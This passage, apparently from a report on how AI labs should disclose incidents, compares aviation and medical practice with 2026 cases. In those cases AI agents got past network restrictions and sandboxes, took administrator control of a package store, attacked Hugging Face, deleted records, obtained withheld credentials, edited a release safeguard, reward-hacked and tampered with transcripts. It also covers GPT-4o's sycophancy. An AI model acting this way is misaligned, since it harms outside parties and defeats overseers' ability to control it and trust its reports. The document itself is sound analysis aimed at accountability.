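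The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates air accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes its investigations as fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties". To support this, Congress barred courts from admitting the agency's final accident report or its finding of probable cause, as Daily Journal's *The Role of the NTSB in Aircraft Accident Litigation* explains. Lawyers can still obtain the underlying factual material, and the NTSB's regulations let them use an investigator's factual report in court. Plaintiffs therefore get the facts but have to prove the cause themselves. A similar rule for AI would protect a lab's analysis of an incident but not its account of what happened, though the lab's lawyers would probably want broader protection.

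### Facts within a month, causes after a year or more

ICAO sets out a schedule for releasing information about accidents that draw heightened public attention. Investigators should release relevant facts in the first days, partly so that the information already circulating is as accurate as possible. Within 30 days, they should publish a preliminary report on the established facts and the progress of the investigation. The final report should follow within 12 months if possible. If it doesn't, the investigators must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

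Investigators must send a preliminary report on a large aircraft's accident to ICAO and the other governments involved within 30 days. ICAO only recommends publishing the report, and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, investigators may mark it confidential.

The NTSB normally publishes its preliminary reports. Its *Media Resources* page for journalists promises one roughly a month after an accident, with no analysis or probable cause. The NTSB asks journalists not to use the report to speculate about the cause, because it contains only part of the evidence that investigators will gather. The final report usually takes much longer than ICAO's 12 months. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months.

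ICAO also recommends a standard format for the final report:

| Heading | Contents |
|---|---|
| Title and synopsis | Operator, aircraft, place and date; who investigated; a brief summary |
| 1. Factual information | 19 subheadings, including the history of the flight, injuries, damage to the aircraft, other damage, crew, weather, communications, flight recorders, wreckage, tests, and the organisations involved and their management |
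| 2. Analysis | Reasoning from the facts to the conclusions |
| 3. Conclusions | Findings, with causes or contributing factors, both immediate and systemic |
| 4. Safety recommendations | Proposals to prevent another accident, and safety actions already taken |
| Appendices | Any other material a reader needs to understand the report |

Two of this format's instructions would be useful to a lab. The analysis may draw only on information that appears in the factual part, so a reader can check every step of the argument against the evidence. If investigators have no information for a factual subheading, or the subheading is irrelevant, they must say so there instead of leaving it out. The first statements about the Hugging Face attack omitted losses to people other than Hugging Face. Under this format, OpenAI would have had to write something under "other damage", even if only that it did not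 know yet.

Investigators circulate a draft before they publish. The governments involved usually have 30 days to comment, and ICAO recommends giving the airline and the manufacturer the same chance. A government can have any of its comments that the investigators reject appended to the report. After publication, a government that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to state what it will do or why it will do nothing. If significant new evidence appears later, the investigators must reopen the case.

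Aviation investigators may not release witness statements, cockpit recordings or their own working opinions for purposes other than the investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. They may include relevant parts of this material in the final report, but never the recorded audio or the names of the people involved. ICAO's reason is that people who expect investigators to expose what they say will stop talking to them.

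### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. One flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The airline had owned the airplane for about three months.

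The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, grounded 171 similar airplanes the next day, before anyone knew the cause. The preliminary report came out on February 6, 32 days after the accident. As FlightGlobal reported, the NTSB had concluded from damage to the plug and fuselage that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were already missing when it began to move. The NTSB had also obtained a photograph from Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, showing the plug closed without its bolts.

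The preliminary report gave no probable cause and made no recommendations. It did not explain why workers had closed the plug without the bolts, or why nobody had noticed. Even so, it showed airlines and regulators what to look for on other airplanes, and it reflected badly on Boeing. An account limited to established facts can be both useful and damaging to the company.

The NTSB lets companies such as Boeing join an investigation as "parties". They provide technical staff and information but take no part in the analysis, and they may not send lawyers or insurers as representatives. Representatives certify in the party agreement that they are there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation, and they agree not to release investigative information without permission.

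Boeing broke this agreement on June 25, 2024, when Elizabeth Lund, its senior vice president for quality, told reporters at a briefing that the bolts were missing because nobody had filled in the paperwork. Two days later, the NTSB (2024) complained in a letter to Boeing's chief executive that she had released non-public information and made "unsubstantiated speculations about possible causes". Some of what she said was inaccurate or new to the investigators. The agency had already warned Boeing once, in March.

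Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information the NTSB was producing. The agency said it would subpoena the company to appear at an August hearing, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question anyone. NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) adds that the agency would give details of the breach to the Department of Justice, which was already investigating the company. Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information* quotes Boeing's apology, in which the company said it had meant to make clear its responsibility for the accident.

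The NTSB argued that an investigation must speak "with one voice", because investigators have to correct any wrong information that gets out, and doing so causes confusion. It also objected that Boeing had presented the investigation as a search for the worker responsible.

That second objection makes more sense in light of the final report, NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), which the agency adopted more than 17 months after the accident. Lund had been right about the paperwork. Workers opened the plug on September 18, 2023, so that others could reach faulty rivets, and nobody created the record that Boeing's rules required. Somebody closed the plug the next day, and without a record, no inspector knew to check it.

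But the investigators went on to ask why a worker might have skipped the record:

- Boeing's instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than rules about when a record was necessary.
- Workers learned unusual tasks on the job, if the chance arose. Boeing had records of opening or removing this type of plug on only six airplanes between 2022 and September 2023, at a factory that built at least 30 a month.
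- The one member of the door team with experience of the task was on leave on both days.
- Boeing had known of problems with compliance for at least ten years, and its fixes had not worked.

The NTSB therefore named as the probable cause Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and listed the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. The NTSB made 19 new recommendations, 11 to the FAA and eight to Boeing. If investigators had stopped at the missing paperwork, the obvious remedy would have been to remind workers to fill it in.

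The investigators never learned who opened the plug, and none of the workers they interviewed said they knew. The agency published its conclusions anyway and recorded this gap among its findings. It also recorded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture, because it had interviewed too few employees and a long work stoppage had prevented a wider survey.

A lab should adopt the NTSB's rule against discussing causes early, but not its rule that only one organisation may speak. Boeing could stay quiet without leaving the public uninformed because the NTSB was publishing the facts. Nobody else publishes the facts of an AI incident, so a lab that stayed quiet as Boeing did would leave the public uninformed. Had Anthropic followed the rule against early explanations, it would not have published its July analysis of Claude's behaviour, which it later partly revised.

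### Near misses that pilots report themselves

ICAO defines a "serious incident" as one in which an accident was highly likely, and notes that it differs from an accident "only in the result". Governments must investigate serious incidents involving all but the lightest aircraft. But many near misses are less serious, and only the people involved know about them.

The United States learned the value of such reports from a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same terrain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots.

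The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

A reporter fills in a form describing what happened. NASA's analysts read it, call the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove identifying information. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. NASA issues alerts about urgent hazards and puts a large share of the anonymised reports in a public database.

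Reporters receive two kinds of protection. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. And if the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will still waive the fine or suspension as long as the pilot:

- filed a report within ten days
- broke the rule inadvertently
- had no other violation in the previous five years
- was not involved in an accident or a crime, and did not lack the competence to fly

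The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record. These limits keep the system from becoming a way to escape responsibility for serious harm.

NASA warns that the reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many people saw it without reporting it. The reports are good for discovering that a hazard exists, which is also what other labs most needed to learn from OpenAI's July announcement.

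A confidential reporting system for AI would have trouble keeping reports anonymous. Thousands of airline pilots fly the same routes in the same types of airplane, so removing a name hides the reporter fairly well. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and a description of a model, a test and a date could identify one of them. Such a system could still collect reports of near misses that labs would otherwise keep to themselves. It couldn't replace public disclosure, because readers deciding how far to trust a lab need to know which incidents happened there.

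### What hospitals tell patients

In medicine, as in AI but not aviation, the organisation where something went wrong usually investigates itself. England has tried to make that process more honest by law. After a public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire hospital scandal, in which patients suffered years of appalling care, the government introduced a statutory duty of candour, which has applied to National Health Service (NHS) bodies since November 2014 and to other registered care providers since April 2015.

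The duty applies to an unintended or unexpected incident during care. For an NHS body, the incident must appear to have caused, or be capable of causing, a patient's death, moderate or severe physical harm, or prolonged psychological harm. As soon as reasonably practicable, a representative must speak to the patient, or to someone acting for them, in person. The representative must:

- give a true account of all the facts the hospital knows at that date
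- explain what further enquiries the hospital thinks appropriate
- apologise

The hospital must then put all this in writing and later send the results of its enquiries. The regulation defines an apology as an expression of sorrow or regret, and under the Compensation Act 2006 an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. A hospital can therefore apologise on the first day, before deciding who was at fault.

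Breaking the duty is a crime with a maximum fine of £2,500. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a court fined University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust £1,600, plus costs, for failing to explain promptly and apologise to the family of a 91-year-old woman who died after an endoscopy. The fine could not have mattered much to a large hospital, though the bad publicity may have mattered more.

Hospitals have long relied on root cause analysis to investigate incidents. A team reconstructs the sequence of events and asks why each step happened until it finds a cause the organisation can change, such as two drugs with similar labels on the same shelf. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, expects this analysis within 45 business days after a hospital learns of a death or other severe harm.

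Root cause analysis has had disappointing results. *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from one American medical centre over eight years. Among the 731 solutions proposed, the most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%). Several types of event kept recurring despite repeated analyses. One hospital's records can't settle how well the method works elsewhere, but the pattern of solutions is familiar, because telling staff to be careful is much easier than redesigning the equipment. The method's name is also misleading, because it suggests that each incident has a single root cause. In 2022 NHS England replaced its framework for serious incidents, which had been built around root cause analysis, with one that lets hospitals choose among methods and covers the whole system of work.

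Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report some near misses, namely malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Under FDA regulations, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event, and the company can still deny that it did. This lets manufacturers report before they understand the cause. They must file a supplement when they learn more.

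The FDA publishes most of these reports in a searchable database and warns that they do not prove causation or show how common a problem is. For about two decades, it also let some manufacturers submit summaries that never appeared in the database. After a Kaiser Health News investigation, it ended the practice in 2019 and released records of more than 5.7 million incidents. Researchers and doctors who had relied on the public database had been using seriously incomplete data. California's annual summaries of AI incidents could also leave readers with incomplete information.

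### Does telling patients lead to more lawsuits?

The best-known evidence that candour benefits a health system comes from the University of Michigan Health System. In 2001 it began to change how it handled injuries to patients. It investigated them, told patients what it found, apologised and offered compensation when its care was at fault, and defended its staff when the care was not at fault.

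Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the system's claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
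| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by about 36% and lawsuits by about 65%. Total liability costs, adjusted for the number of patients, fell by 59%.

The programme may not have caused all of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The health system also employed its own doctors and insured itself, so it could decide alone to admit an error and pay for it. A hospital whose doctors have separate insurers can't do that as easily.

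In a later, better-designed study, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not get worse at any of them. This result is more modest than Michigan's and probably more realistic.

Evidence on apology laws points the other way. These laws keep a doctor's apology out of evidence in a malpractice trial, and legislators hoped they would lead doctors to apologise more and patients to sue less. When *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) was written, 39 states and the District of Columbia had passed them. The study used eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of the doctors in one specialty across the country. It found that the laws increased both the probability of a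 lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but had no substantial effect on either for surgeons.

The researchers suggest this is because an apology may be the first sign a patient gets that something went wrong. A lawyer can then look for other evidence of the error, even though the apology itself is inadmissible. Surgical errors are often more obvious, so an apology gives the patient less new information.

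The two sets of results are compatible because Michigan's patients got an investigation, an explanation and, where appropriate, money, while an apology law guarantees none of these. The study also could not observe which doctors had apologised. Most of the laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so a doctor's admission of a mistake could still be used in court. Taken together, the results suggest that an apology without the rest of the programme may well increase claims.

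Neither result transfers easily to a lab's public disclosure. Michigan spoke privately to people it had injured and could settle with them immediately. A lab's public account also reaches regulators, competitors and people with no claim, and paying a victim would not have prevented California from suing OpenAI. The medical evidence is more relevant to the private notices a lab sends to affected parties. It gives some support for a full explanation with an offer to make up for the damage, and some reason to doubt that expressing regret alone will help.

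### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference is that AI has no investigator like the NTSB, which can subpoena witnesses and records, enter an accident site, take possession of evidence and decide how anyone may test it. If a company that is a party to an NTSB investigation conducts an internal review, it must hand over the findings and identify any privileged material in them. Nobody has comparable powers over an AI lab for the sole purpose of preventing another incident. California's attorney general can subpoena OpenAI, but to enforce the law against it. METR had access to OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI invited it.

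AI labs also have no equivalent of a flight recorder. Regulators decide what an airliner must record, and after an accident the airline has to preserve the recordings until the NTSB takes them. A lab decides for itself what to log, keeps the logs on its own computers and chooses who sees them. Its agents may also tamper with the transcripts, as some of OpenAI's did.

Aviation records can be incomplete too. The cockpit voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time, so it recorded over the accident. The NTSB lists more than 20 investigations since 2018 with the same problem. Aviation's advantage is that an outside agency discovered the loss, published it and pressed for 25-hour recorders. When a lab's logs are incomplete, readers will normally know only if the lab tells them.

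The difference in how well investigators understand causes may last longest. Engineers understand how metal parts fail. The NTSB could tell that the four bolts had been missing because the metal around their holes lacked the damage that bolts would have left as the plug moved. Researchers have no equally settled way to determine why a model attacked a real company when it could have stopped, and the model's chain of thought is only partial evidence.

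Labs largely can't reproduce the reliability of an accident report, but that is not a reason to reject its format. A lab can publish the established facts first and its analysis later without an outside investigator, and it can mark which is which without a theory of why models misbehave. Hospitals in England already do something close to this. They hold their own records, mostly investigate themselves, and often can't tell at first whether a patient died from the treatment or the illness. The law still requires them to say what they know, what they will look into and, later, what they found.

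Staged reports do not stop a lab from leaving out facts. Anthropic's first statement omitted Claude's deletion of records, and readers could not have detected the omission even if the company had carefully separated facts from causes. A fixed list of headings would help a little, because a lab that knew of the deletion would have to leave it out of a section on damage, which is harder to excuse than never raising the subject.

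Separating fact from cause also takes more care for a model than for an airplane. "The agent deleted the records" is a fact if the logs confirm it, but "the agent deleted the records because it thought it was in a simulation" is an explanation, even when the agent wrote something similar in its chain of thought. A preliminary report can quote what the agent wrote, with a timestamp, but should leave the question of whether the agent acted for that reason to the final report.

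## Which incidents need their own disclosure, and which belong in a system card?

Before the summer of 2026, the public learned about misconduct by AI agents mainly from system cards, the documents labs publish with new models to describe their abilities, tests and risks. System cards are good for describing a model's general tendencies but poor for telling people about a particular event, especially one that affected somebody outside the lab.

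### What a system card can and can't do

Labs publish a very detailed system card with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners, is about 245 pages long. Anthropic's staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts for its alignment chapter alone.

System cards also allow comparisons, because a lab can run the same test on an old model and a new one. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had two models redo the last step of each with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An incident report can't offer this kind of comparison, because an incident usually involves one or two models in circumstances that nobody controlled.

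After an incident, a system card can show whether newer models still have the same problem. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra with a message board containing unauthorised instructions, much like the board its agents had set up in July. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. In a simulation AISI built based on recent supply-chain attacks by AI models, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

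A system card can disclose an incident too late, because it comes out when the model does, regardless of when the incident happened. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24 and published the card on April 7, six weeks later. That delay is fine for test scores but much too long for someone who needs to replace a stolen password.

Some models never get a system card, including the internal research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack and one of Anthropic's incidents. Publishing a card doesn't notify victims, because a company that an agent has broken into has no reason to read 245 pages about a product it may not use. Cards also mix test results with real events, sometimes in the same list.

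### How labs have reported real misconduct in cards

Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's misconduct prominently, in Section 4.1.1, which opens the alignment chapter on page 54 under the heading "Introduction and highlight: rare, highly-capable reckless actions". On page 57 Anthropic reports "a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment", nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped every user's similar evaluations. In others it obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, or hid changes it had no permission to make. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

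This is unusually candid, but it is hard to use as an incident report. The first item on the list is an escape from a sandbox during a test in which a simulated user had told the model to try to escape. The model also posted details of the escape on public websites, which nobody had told it to do. The list has no dates, and readers have to look closely to see that the escape happened in a test and the stopped evaluations did not.

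The finding most relevant to other labs is in section 4.2.2.1, on page 66. During training, the model had "occasionally circumvented network restrictions" to reach the internet and download data that let it shortcut its task. Anthropic found attempts in about 0.05% of training episodes and successes in about 0.01%. It called the behaviour highly concerning but reported it under reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. Seven weeks after the card came out, agents in OpenAI's training runs had also found a way onto the internet. A separate notice in April might have prompted OpenAI to check, as OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to do in July.

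OpenAI took a different approach in the GPT-6 Astra card, which it later extended to cover GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Hugging Face attack appears only as background. In section 3 OpenAI mentions the stricter controls it introduced afterward, and in section 8.6 it notes that misbehaviour can occasionally be more severe, "as happened with prior models during the Hugging Face incident". The detailed examples in section 8.6 all come from simulations. In one, Astra edited a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code and then tried to release the code. Covering the attack so briefly in the card works well, but only because OpenAI had published its full report on the attack eight days earlier.

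Anthropic has since argued that its system cards had already covered the problems behind its own incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two of these problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that previous cards described both. In September Anthropic called the incidents more severe instances of these problems, not "categorically new failure modes". As precedents, it cited Claude Fable 5 reasoning its way into price-fixing in a business simulation and Mythos Preview searching for credentials.

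The argument holds for the kind of behaviour but not for its severity. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, but rated its behaviour better than that of every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview and the roughly comparable Opus 4.8. By September, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models it tested to attack outside parties. In one simulation it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

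Mythos 5 had probably already uploaded its malicious package to PyPI when the June card came out, because the attack happened in a type of evaluation that Anthropic regularly runs before release. Nobody had noticed the attack yet, so the card couldn't have included it.

### Two post-mortems from 2025

Labs had published stand-alone accounts before, usually when a released product behaved badly in public. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and that week posted a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which Simon Willison found "relatively thin".

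On May 2, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company explained that it had started rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings from users. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it now called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, compared the account to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

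OpenAI left out the effects on users. It acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, but it didn't estimate how many people had used the update or say whether it had looked for anyone who was harmed. A system card wouldn't have covered any of this. OpenAI wrote that it describes safety testing in cards for "big new launches", and it didn't announce this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

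xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a more notorious failure that July, when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement at length. An update on the night of July 7 had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible and published them, including one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It also published the new system prompt.

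Outsiders could therefore examine the instructions, which OpenAI's readers could not do with a reward signal. But in the passages Engadget quotes, xAI didn't explain how the old instructions returned, why no test caught them or how many people saw the posts.

xAI also called the episode isolated and blamed the system prompt instead of the underlying model, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Neither claim is convincing. Two months earlier, another change to Grok's system prompt had led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, a case discussed by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. And none of the published lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the prompt alone can't explain what Grok wrote.

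### METR's collection of incidents

METR has tried to collect what is known about misconduct by agents. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

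Without METR, the public would probably not have seen 20 of the 44 cases (45%). That share depends heavily on what METR chose to include. It listed the 18 most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and listing them all would have raised the share above 80%.

Only two cases came from companies' private records, even though Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR non-public information for the risk report behind the collection. The labs may have had few other incidents serious enough to mention, or they may have shared only a few. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept quiet about or failed to catch.

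All 24 public cases came from Anthropic and OpenAI, 13 of them from the Mythos Preview card. A lab that publishes more will look worse in any collection based on public documents, so these counts don't show that Google's and Meta's agents behave better.

The cards were also often too brief for METR, which grades each case by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived. It found many cases hard to grade because public information was limited. Anthropic had reported "a few dozen" significant incidents with Mythos Preview, but METR found enough detail to list only 13 from that card. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing one model at its public release. The same reasoning applies to incidents, which can happen between releases and can involve models that nobody outside the lab will ever use.

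### When an incident needs its own disclosure

There are four plausible grounds for publishing a separate account. They set a much lower bar than California's SB 53, whose criteria mostly require deaths, injuries or enormous losses.

**The incident affected someone outside the lab.** This is the easiest test to apply, and all three of the summer's cases meet it. It needs some lower limit for released products, because chatbots give users wrong answers every day.

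**The model defeated a safeguard.** The July 19 intrusion into OpenAI's own research cluster would qualify even though it affected no one outside the company. The safeguard may also belong to someone else. In a June 2026 case on the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated blocks and into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. A test that asks a model to escape from a sandbox shouldn't count unless the model goes further than asked.

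**The behaviour is new in kind or severity.** This is the least reliable ground for separate disclosure, because the lab decides what counts as new and almost any misconduct resembles something in an earlier system card. If Anthropic had published only "categorically new failure modes", its summer incidents could have waited for the next card. Novelty is a good reason to publish, but a lab shouldn't withhold an incident just because it resembles earlier ones.

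An incident needs its own disclosure when an earlier public claim is now false. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and in September it withdrew that judgement. Readers who relied on the first statement needed to hear about the change directly. The same applies when an incident undermines a system card's ranking of a model, as happened with Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, is a useful borderline case. It groups several minor incidents into four categories, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the details. Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form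 on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

| Case | Outsiders affected? | Safeguard defeated? | New in kind or severity? | Earlier claim false? | Suitable disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview in internal use, early 2026 | Little sign of it | Yes | Yes, in severity | None known | Short separate report at the time; analysis in the card |
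| Visa applications, May and August 2026 | Yes | No | No | None known | Notice to the department; entry in a periodic report |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | Yes, ChatGPT users | No | Yes, in severity | None known | Full post-mortem |

The Mythos Preview result is the most debatable. A short account in March of agents getting around network restrictions need not have named the model or its abilities, and other labs could have used it immediately. Anthropic could reply that a separate report then would have revealed an unannounced model, and that it later gave the incidents a prominent place in the system card.

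A full investigation of the visa applications would have been excessive. Anthropic was roughly right to tell the agencies and the White House, and to publish a single report on several minor cases.

Even a short account needs information that cards seldom provide about a single event. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident with an AI agent into three groups:

- System factors, such as training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools).
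- Contextual factors, meaning the task, the tools available and the information the agent received.
- Cognitive errors, which are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

To investigate these, they ask for activity logs (including prompts and, where available, the chain of thought), documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Because some of this material is sensitive, they separate what an incident report should include from what a lab should keep for investigators who ask for it.

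A system card already supplies part of the documentation, so an incident report can refer to it and focus on the logs and tools. In the visa case, the practice form's failure to load would be a contextual factor, and Claude's treating the real form as an acceptable substitute would be a cognitive error. Whatever in Claude's training made the substitution seem acceptable would be a system factor, and is much harder to establish.

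In September Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing, outside system cards, what it learns about its models, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". It has since begun publishing these reports, and it presented the October one as part of an effort to publish stand-alone reports more often, alongside its system cards and the risk reports it issues every three to six months. The opening of the October report explains why Anthropic left out names and details but doesn't give a rule for choosing incidents, and Anthropic does not appear to have published one by early December. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a month without a report means that nothing happened or that nothing met Anthropic's standard.

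### Would reporting every near miss bury the serious ones?

This objection has some force. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, the monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour by Astra, such as overstating success, in 13.62% of tasks, which is more than 7,000 cases, compared with 34 serious ones. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, from May through July. Few people would read 7,000 separate reports, and a lab that wanted to hide a bad incident could publish it among them.

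The US government may soon face the same problem. After Anthropic's October report, a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it then put an official in charge of designing a way for labs to flag "breaches, hacks, and other incidents". Unless the process defines "other incidents", labs could report almost anything or almost nothing.

A lab can treat minor and serious incidents differently. METR wants labs to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A lab could publish counts of minor incidents by type and severity every few months, with some typical examples, and write a separate account of any incident that meets one of the four grounds. NASA sorts pilots' reports in much the same way.

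This arrangement depends on how the lab grades severity. On OpenAI's scale of 0 to 4, level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 requires the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan, and in September OpenAI said that only false positives and artificial tests had triggered it. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore presumably count as level 3, the same as a single deletion made without asking. The scale is useful for tracking a model's conduct, but a lab deciding what to publish also has to grade the consequences.

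Some near misses deserve a separate report even when the consequences are slight. When OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet in May, they had not yet attacked Hugging Face. A scale based only on damage would have ranked the episode near the bottom, even though it was the best warning anyone had of what happened in July.

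## How soon should a lab publish, and how should it correct itself?

Whether OpenAI was quick to disclose its models' part in the Hugging Face attack depends on which alert you count from. It made the announcement on July 21, 2026, two days after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. But another alert had gone off on June 27, 24 days before the announcement. Staff had traced that one to agents in the same evaluation, ExploitGym, and let the run continue.

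The table below gives the main dates for the four organisations that published accounts that summer. "First signal" means the first sign of trouble that staff or their monitoring tools picked up. "Recognition" means the point at which Hugging Face understood that somebody had broken in, or at which the other three understood that agents under test had acted against outsiders.

| | Earliest known event | First signal | Recognition | First public statement | Full report |
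|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 9 | July 13–15 | July 13–15 | July 16 | July 27 |
| OpenAI | May 26 (agents reach the internet) | Late May | July 20 | July 21 | August 26 |
| Anthropic | April (later corrected to January) | July 23 | July 24 | July 30 | September 9 |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | July 28 | August 4 | August 4 |

Hugging Face's dates include a range because Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16 only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Anthropic gave a month, not a day, for its earliest incidents. The intervals, in days, are:

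| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest event to first statement | 7 | 56 | 91–120 | 10 |
| First signal to first statement | 1–3 | About 56 | 7 | 7 |
| Recognition to first statement | 1–3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| First statement to full report | 11 | 36 | 41 | 0 |

Measured from recognition, OpenAI was at least as fast as anyone. Measured from the first signal, it was the slowest by seven weeks.

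Anthropic's seven days from first signal also make it look faster than it was, because nobody was monitoring its tests as they ran and there was no signal until Anthropic went looking for one. The evidence was already in its files. Anthropic found that in all four runs that attacked the same company, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. If outsiders judged labs only by how fast they responded to a first signal, a lab could improve its record by monitoring less. A disclosure therefore also needs the date of the earliest event.

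### Who knew what before July 19

OpenAI's August report contains most of what an outsider would need to judge its response. OpenAI describes these moments:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool flagged systematic probing inside the research network. Responders linked it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
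- **July 5.** After the package store failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it and created a permanent account for themselves.
- **July 17.** Having read Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.
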